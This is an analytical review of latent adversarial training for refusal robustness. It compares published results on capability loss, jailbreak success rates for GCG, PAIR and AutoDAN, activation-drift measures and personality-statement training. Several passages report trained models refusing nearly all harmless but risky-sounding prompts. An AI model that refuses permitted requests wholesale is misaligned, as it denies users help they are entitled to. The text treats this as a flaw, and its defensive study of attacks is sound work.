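Whitened LAT lowered familiarity by 4 to 19% compared with unlearning without LAT, far less than ordinary LAT did on the Spanish, plea and summary prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the whitened version as a better trade-off because adding it raised the MMLU score by 0.8 percentage points, whereas adding ordinary LAT lowered it by 1.7 points. But the two LAT models had almost the same final score, 0.440 and 0.439. The changes differ because unlearning without LAT lowered MMLU more in the whitened version of the experiment.

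The effect of whitening alone is unknown because the whitened version also trained small added matrices instead of the full weights, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test those matrices with an ordinary limit on the disturbances. They measured only the models' behaviour, so their results can't show whether the disturbances used coherent features, as the researchers had hoped.

Whitening may not be enough. If an adversary moves an activation by a tenth of a standard deviation along each of 4,096 directions, the disturbance has a whitened length of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, a tenth of the typical whitened distance between an activation and the average. Each movement is small and ordinary, but nobody may be able to name the combination. Whitening stops the adversary from going far outside the normal range along any one direction, but the tail in the earlier example consists entirely of small movements.

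### Disturbances that are readable by construction

A stricter approach allows only disturbances that already have a description. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) did this for adversarial training on embeddings. The adversary could move a word's embedding only toward the embeddings of other existing words, so people could read each disturbance as a push from one word toward others. The method matched or beat unrestricted adversarial training on sentiment classification, topic classification and grammatical error detection.

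That is encouraging, because developers may not have to give up much to get disturbances they can read. But the tasks were much simpler than refusal, and the method depends on the embedding layer having a vector for every word. A middle layer has no such set of vectors, so developers would have to supply one, for example from an autoencoder's latents. The disturbances would be only as meaningful as those latents.

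Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, restrict their gradient search to multiplying activation vectors that the model has already computed, which strengthens, weakens or reverses them. This restriction works at any layer. One of their examples is to make a model complete "Rome is in" with "Italy" when it would have answered "France". On synthetic tasks, scaling was about as effective as adding a steering vector and changed far less of the model's computation, so the researchers could pinpoint the components responsible.

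It would be useful to try limiting the adversary in LAT to scaling the model's activations. The adversary could not introduce a pattern foreign to the model, and each scaling factor it chose would apply to a particular layer and token. This would identify where the adversary acts, but an activation usually represents many concepts at once, and scaling it changes all of them together.

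## Changes outside the behaviour being trained

Refusal, arithmetic and ordinary conversation all depend on the same weights, so a LAT run that targets dangerous requests can also change how a model solves a sum or answers a medical question. The model may lose an ability, or keep it but start refusing harmless requests. Its activations may also change without affecting its answers on any test. Suitable benchmarks can detect lost abilities and needless refusals, but researchers can find hidden changes only by comparing activations.

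### What LAT costs on benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from groups that tested LAT as a rival to their own method. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama 3 and Llama 2, and Assogba and colleagues tested it on four newer models. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions. The groups used different settings and possibly different LAT models, so only the before-and-after comparison within each row is reliable.

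| Study | Model | MMLU | Another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% → 61.3% | Harmless requests answered: 100% → 99.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 63.0% → 61.3% | GSM8K: 75.4% → 45.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 46.4% → 43.8% | GSM8K: 24.4% → 7.7% |
| Assogba and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% → 58.7% | IFEval: 84.5% → 17.4% |
| Assogba and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 72.3% → 70.5% | IFEval: 81.1% → 25.7% |
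| Assogba and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 56.8% → 56.7% | IFEval: 65.7% → 44.6% |
| Assogba and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% → 72.7% | IFEval: 80.2% → 76.5% |

MMLU fell by less than 3 points in six of the seven rows, while GSM8K or IFEval often collapsed. One reason may be that researchers usually score multiple-choice tests such as MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives the four answer letters. If a model gives 90% to a word that opens a refusal, 6% to the correct letter B and 1% to each of the other letters, it gets full marks, although it would have refused in conversation. GSM8K and IFEval require a written reply, so a refusal would lower the score.

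A lower GSM8K score could mean that the model has become worse at maths, or that it refuses more questions or gives more garbled replies. To find out which, researchers would have to sort the wrong answers into miscalculations, refusals and gibberish.

The perturbations seem to cause most of the capability loss on Llama 3. Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training without an adversary left MMLU at 63.9% and also scored higher than their full method on MT-Bench, which scores replies in conversation. In their other experiments, LAT lowered MMLU by less than one point when added to DPO and by 1.2 points when added to RMU. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, adding LAT lowered RMU's score from 35.8% to 33.7% but raised gradient ascent's from 30.2% to 32.1%.

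The results differ most for Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT lowered its MT-Bench score from 0.633 to 0.586, while Le and colleagues found a drop from 0.632 to 0.189. Sheshadri's group scored only one turn of each conversation, but this doesn't explain the difference, because Le's group's first-turn score fell from 0.687 to 0.238. The two groups may have tested different LAT models or used different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

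The two studies also report different results on harmless requests. The share that Llama 2 answered fell only from 97.6% to 96.2% in the first study, but its score on these requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13 in the second. The first study detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so it would have counted gibberish or an unusually worded refusal as an answer.

The clearest evidence of over-refusal comes from *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous from the OR-Bench test set. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model refused 53% of them before LAT and 99% afterwards. The researchers had stopped training when the model's general benchmark scores began to fall, so those scores barely reflected the over-refusal. R2D2 also went through a stage of refusing everything,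 and a low attack success rate means little in a model that refuses everything.

### LAT compared with a sparse-autoencoder defence

Assogba and colleagues developed a defence that adjusts selected autoencoder latents while the model runs, without changing its weights. They scored safety as 100 minus the average harmfulness of replies to jailbreak prompts, and utility as the average of MMLU, IFEval and fluency.

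After LAT, the models that were safest had also lost the most utility:

| Model | Safety after LAT | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.5 | 1.7 |

This pattern could arise because the adversary was stronger on some models than on others. The researchers give a single size limit for LAT, 6.0, and a disturbance of that length is relatively larger in a model with shorter activations. They don't report the activation lengths, so this is only a guess. Their description of LAT also doesn't mention a benign loss, which might explain why Llama 3.1 lost far more than Llama 3 did in the original experiments. A missing benign loss can't be the main reason for the differences within the table, since they describe one procedure for all four models.

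A developer can choose how strongly to apply the autoencoder defence, whereas LAT gives only one result for each training run. When the researchers allowed no part of the utility score to fall by more than 10 points, the autoencoder defence raised the safety of Llama 3.1 from 67.5 to 74.1 and lowered its utility by 3.9 points. On Qwen 2.5, however, LAT was better on both measures, with a safety of 79.5 and a utility of 83.1, compared with 70.4 and 79.5 for the autoencoder defence under the same restriction.

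Assogba and colleagues write that their autoencoder defence matches LAT's safety on Llama 3.1 with much better utility. At its safest setting, the defence reaches a safety of 99.3 but a utility of only 31.2, below LAT's 35.9, so the advantage must come from intermediate settings that their table doesn't list. LAT's lead at the safest setting depends on the fluency score, which measures how well written the replies to harmful requests are. Averaging only MMLU and IFEval, which a user with ordinary requests would care about more, gives 46.9 for the autoencoder defence and 38.1 for LAT.

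The researchers also show that, for fixed settings, their defence amounts to adding the same vector to one layer's activations at every token except a few special ones. The change to that layer is therefore known exactly, but its effects on the rest of the model are hard to predict. After LAT, even the change to the activations is unknown until someone measures it.

### How to measure changes in the activations

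The simplest measure is activation drift. Researchers run the same ordinary text through both models and calculate how far each activation has moved, as a share of its original length:

drift = ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖

Drift is large whenever the coordinates change, even if the information doesn't. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing how the activations for different tokens are arranged relative to one another. Put the activations of one model in a table X and those of the other in a table Y, with one row per token, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is

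CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and uniform scaling, and 0 when the two tables are uncorrelated.

Suppose a layer represents four requests as (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first number stands for the topic, and the second is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The table shows three changes that training might make. The old probe is a linear probe for harmfulness trained before the change, and the new probe is trained after it.

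| Change | Drift | CKA | Old probe's accuracy | New probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every activation | 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Rotate every activation by 90° | 141% | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Set the second number to zero | 10% | 0.99995 | 50% | 50% |

Only the last change destroys information, but it causes the smallest drift and almost no change in CKA, because the topic varies ten times as much as harmfulness and dominates both measures. A CKA near 1 after LAT would therefore be weak evidence that the model still represents harmfulness as before. Both the old probe and a newly trained one are needed, because the old probe also fails when the information has only moved.

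Researchers can also take a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before latent adversarial training, run the model's activations after that training through it, and measure how much variance it fails to reconstruct. If it reconstructs them about as well as before, the old directions are still enough to describe the activations. The latents might still affect the model differently. Assogba and colleagues compared 13 autoencoders for Gemma models and found that neither reconstruction quality nor sparsity consistently predicted how well steering with them worked.

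They also provide some evidence that an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can remain useful afterwards. They steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model with an autoencoder whose label indicates that it was trained on the model before chat training. This raised safety from 53.9 to 63.3 and lowered utility by 3.4 points. LAT may change the activations more or less than chat training does, so the test would have to be repeated on a LAT model.

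A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once. It reads the activations of models A and B on the same token, produces a single list of latents z, and rebuilds each activation with a separate set of directions:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + z₁v₁ᴬ + z₂v₂ᴬ + …

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + z₁v₁ᴮ + z₂v₂ᴮ + …

If vⱼᴬ has length 1 and vⱼᴮ has length close to 0, latent j exists only in the original model. If both have length 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.2, the latent exists in both models but along different directions. For LAT, the most interesting latents would be those that appear only after training and respond to harmful requests, because people could read the texts that activate them and try to name them.

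Crosscoders can also make a weak latent that both models share look specific to one of them, because their training penalises long directions to keep the latents sparse. Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so a fair comparison would include a copy trained on the same refusals without an adversary, to separate the effect of the disturbances from that of the data.

Sheshadri et al., Le et al., Assogba et al. and Merzouk et al. all judge their LAT models by outputs. Abbas et al. examined internal representations, but neither the lower separability nor the early-layer breakdown they found measures how activations on ordinary text changed.

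### Why a KL loss doesn't hold the activations still

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the KL loss they used for Llama 3 preserves abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning when the benign training data is worse than what the model can already write, because the model only has to match its own earlier predictions.

The KL loss limits changes in the output, but different activations can give the same output. If training rotated every activation at layer 8 by 90° and the later layers learned to rotate it back, the predictions would be identical and the KL loss would be zero, but the old probe in the example would still fall to chance. The KL loss also would not stop the model from resisting the adversary by doubling the activations at layer 8 and halving them later.

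A complete rotation is unlikely, since training would have to change many weights for no gain. Smaller changes are more plausible, especially along directions that hardly affect the next token on harmless prompts. The KL loss covers only the prompts in the benign dataset, so it does not directly protect the model's behaviour on other text. Because it is a penalty rather than a fixed limit, training can also change the model's predictions slightly in exchange for more robustness. MMLU fell by 2.5 points despite the penalty.

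RMU's retain-set loss acts directly on the activations. Adding a similar term to LAT at several layers would limit how much the activations drift on the text it covers, but it might make refusal harder to train if the model needs to reorganise those layers to resist the adversary.

### Harmless training that reduces harmful answers

Beneficial side effects can provide evidence about what training changed. If LAT on one topic also improves behaviour on a very different one, the two behaviours presumably share some internal mechanism.

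Le et al. and Merzouk et al. tested this with statements from personality questionnaires. The two teams overlap, so the second study isn't an independent replication. Le et al. trained Llama 3 and Llama 2 on 66 short statements, none of which asked for anything dangerous. The models had to agree with 45 statements about traits such as following rules and cooperating, and disagree with 21 about traits such as malice and flattery. The rest of the training followed targeted LAT, with the wrong answer as the adversary's target.

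On Llama 3, the success rate of direct harmful requests fell from 17% to 5%, GCG attacks from 27% to 0% and PAIR attacks from 25% to 3%. Llama 2 improved much less, with GCG's success rate falling only from 40% to 34%. A version trained for more robustness, which lost more ability, reduced that rate to 16%.

The method damaged Llama 3's maths far less than LAT did, lowering its GSM8K score from 75.4% to 73.7%. But its MMLU score fell to 61.4%, almost the same as with LAT, and its MT-Bench score fell from 0.794 to 0.734, a larger drop than with LAT. Le and colleagues claim a worst-case loss of 0.9%, which doesn't match these figures.

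Merzouk and colleagues changed the design so that, in their main version, all 66 statements describe undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", and the correct reply is always "I do not agree with this statement". The adversary perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Training uses no KL loss or other benign loss, and the researchers stopped training Qwen 3 after 30 steps because the model's abilities began to decline after that. By that point, almost every attack had a success rate at or near zero, and scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a test of truthfulness had barely changed.

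They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for eight steps with the same settings. Averaged over six attacks, the success rate fell by 82%. MMLU stayed at 61%, but accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 59%. That test is closer to ordinary text prediction than MMLU is, so the MMLU score may understate the effect of training on the model's general use of language.

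### A broad concept or a habit of disagreeing?

Merzouk and colleagues hypothesise that representations of personality share structure with harm avoidance, so that stabilising one protects the other. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer "no" regardless of the statement. In their main version, every training example has the same answer, so a model could reach a low loss without using the content of the statements.

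The test on harmless prompts gives evidence against the simpler explanation, that the model learned a general habit of disagreeing. The trained Qwen model refused 66% of the OR-Bench prompts, up from 53%, compared with 99% for LAT. Suppose each request has a refusal score, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses when the score is above a threshold. A general habit of disagreeing would raise every score by the same amount, and an increase of 0.34 turns 53% into 66%. If 20% of harmful requests had succeeded before training, the same increase would cut that only to about 12%, whereas a version of the method reached 4%. The increase would be enough to reach 4% only if the success rate had started at about 8% or lower.

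The same calculation gives the opposite result for LAT. Raising refusals from 53% to 99% takes an increase of 2.25, which would cut a success rate of 20% to about 0.1%. LAT's robustness on this model could therefore be explained by the model refusing more of everything, without any improvement in recognising harm.

The earlier study weakens the case for the personality method. Le and colleagues report that their version refused 97.3% of the OR-Bench prompts, close to LAT's 99.6%. They give no figure for the untrained model and don't say which model they tested, so it's unclear how much of the refusal came from training. Most of their training answers were agreements, so a learned habit of saying "I do not agree" probably didn't cause the refusals. The adversary may instead have strengthened the model's existing tendencies, which often include refusing risky-sounding requests.

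The control experiments also conflict. When Le and colleagues reversed the correct answers, so that the model learned to agree with malice and disagree with cooperation, one attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% before any training. The content of the statements therefore mattered. Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers and statements about irrelevant traits such as artistic interests could all eventually lower the success rate of direct requests, but they severely damaged the model's abilities. At a success rate of 5%, the main version kept at least 19% more of its score on a small version of MMLU than the others did.

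After training, 33% of plain harmful requests to Mistral still succeeded, but only 3% did when GCG added its optimised string of tokens, and 1% under AutoDAN. A model with a better grasp of harm should refuse the plain request at least as often as the disguised one. Mistral seems to react to unusual text, either by refusing or by giving a useless reply. It had only eight steps of training, so longer training might close the gap.

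Labunets's chemistry experiment is a precedent for refusal without a concept of harm. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction that their method strengthens with the refusal direction computed from harmful requests. Nearly parallel directions would show that disagreement and refusal share a mechanism, but not that the mechanism represents harm. A more informative test would be to ask the trained model whether it agrees with statements it never saw in training, some admirable, some malicious and some about the weather. The model would agree with the admirable ones if it had learned something about character, but would reject them too if it had only learned to disagree.
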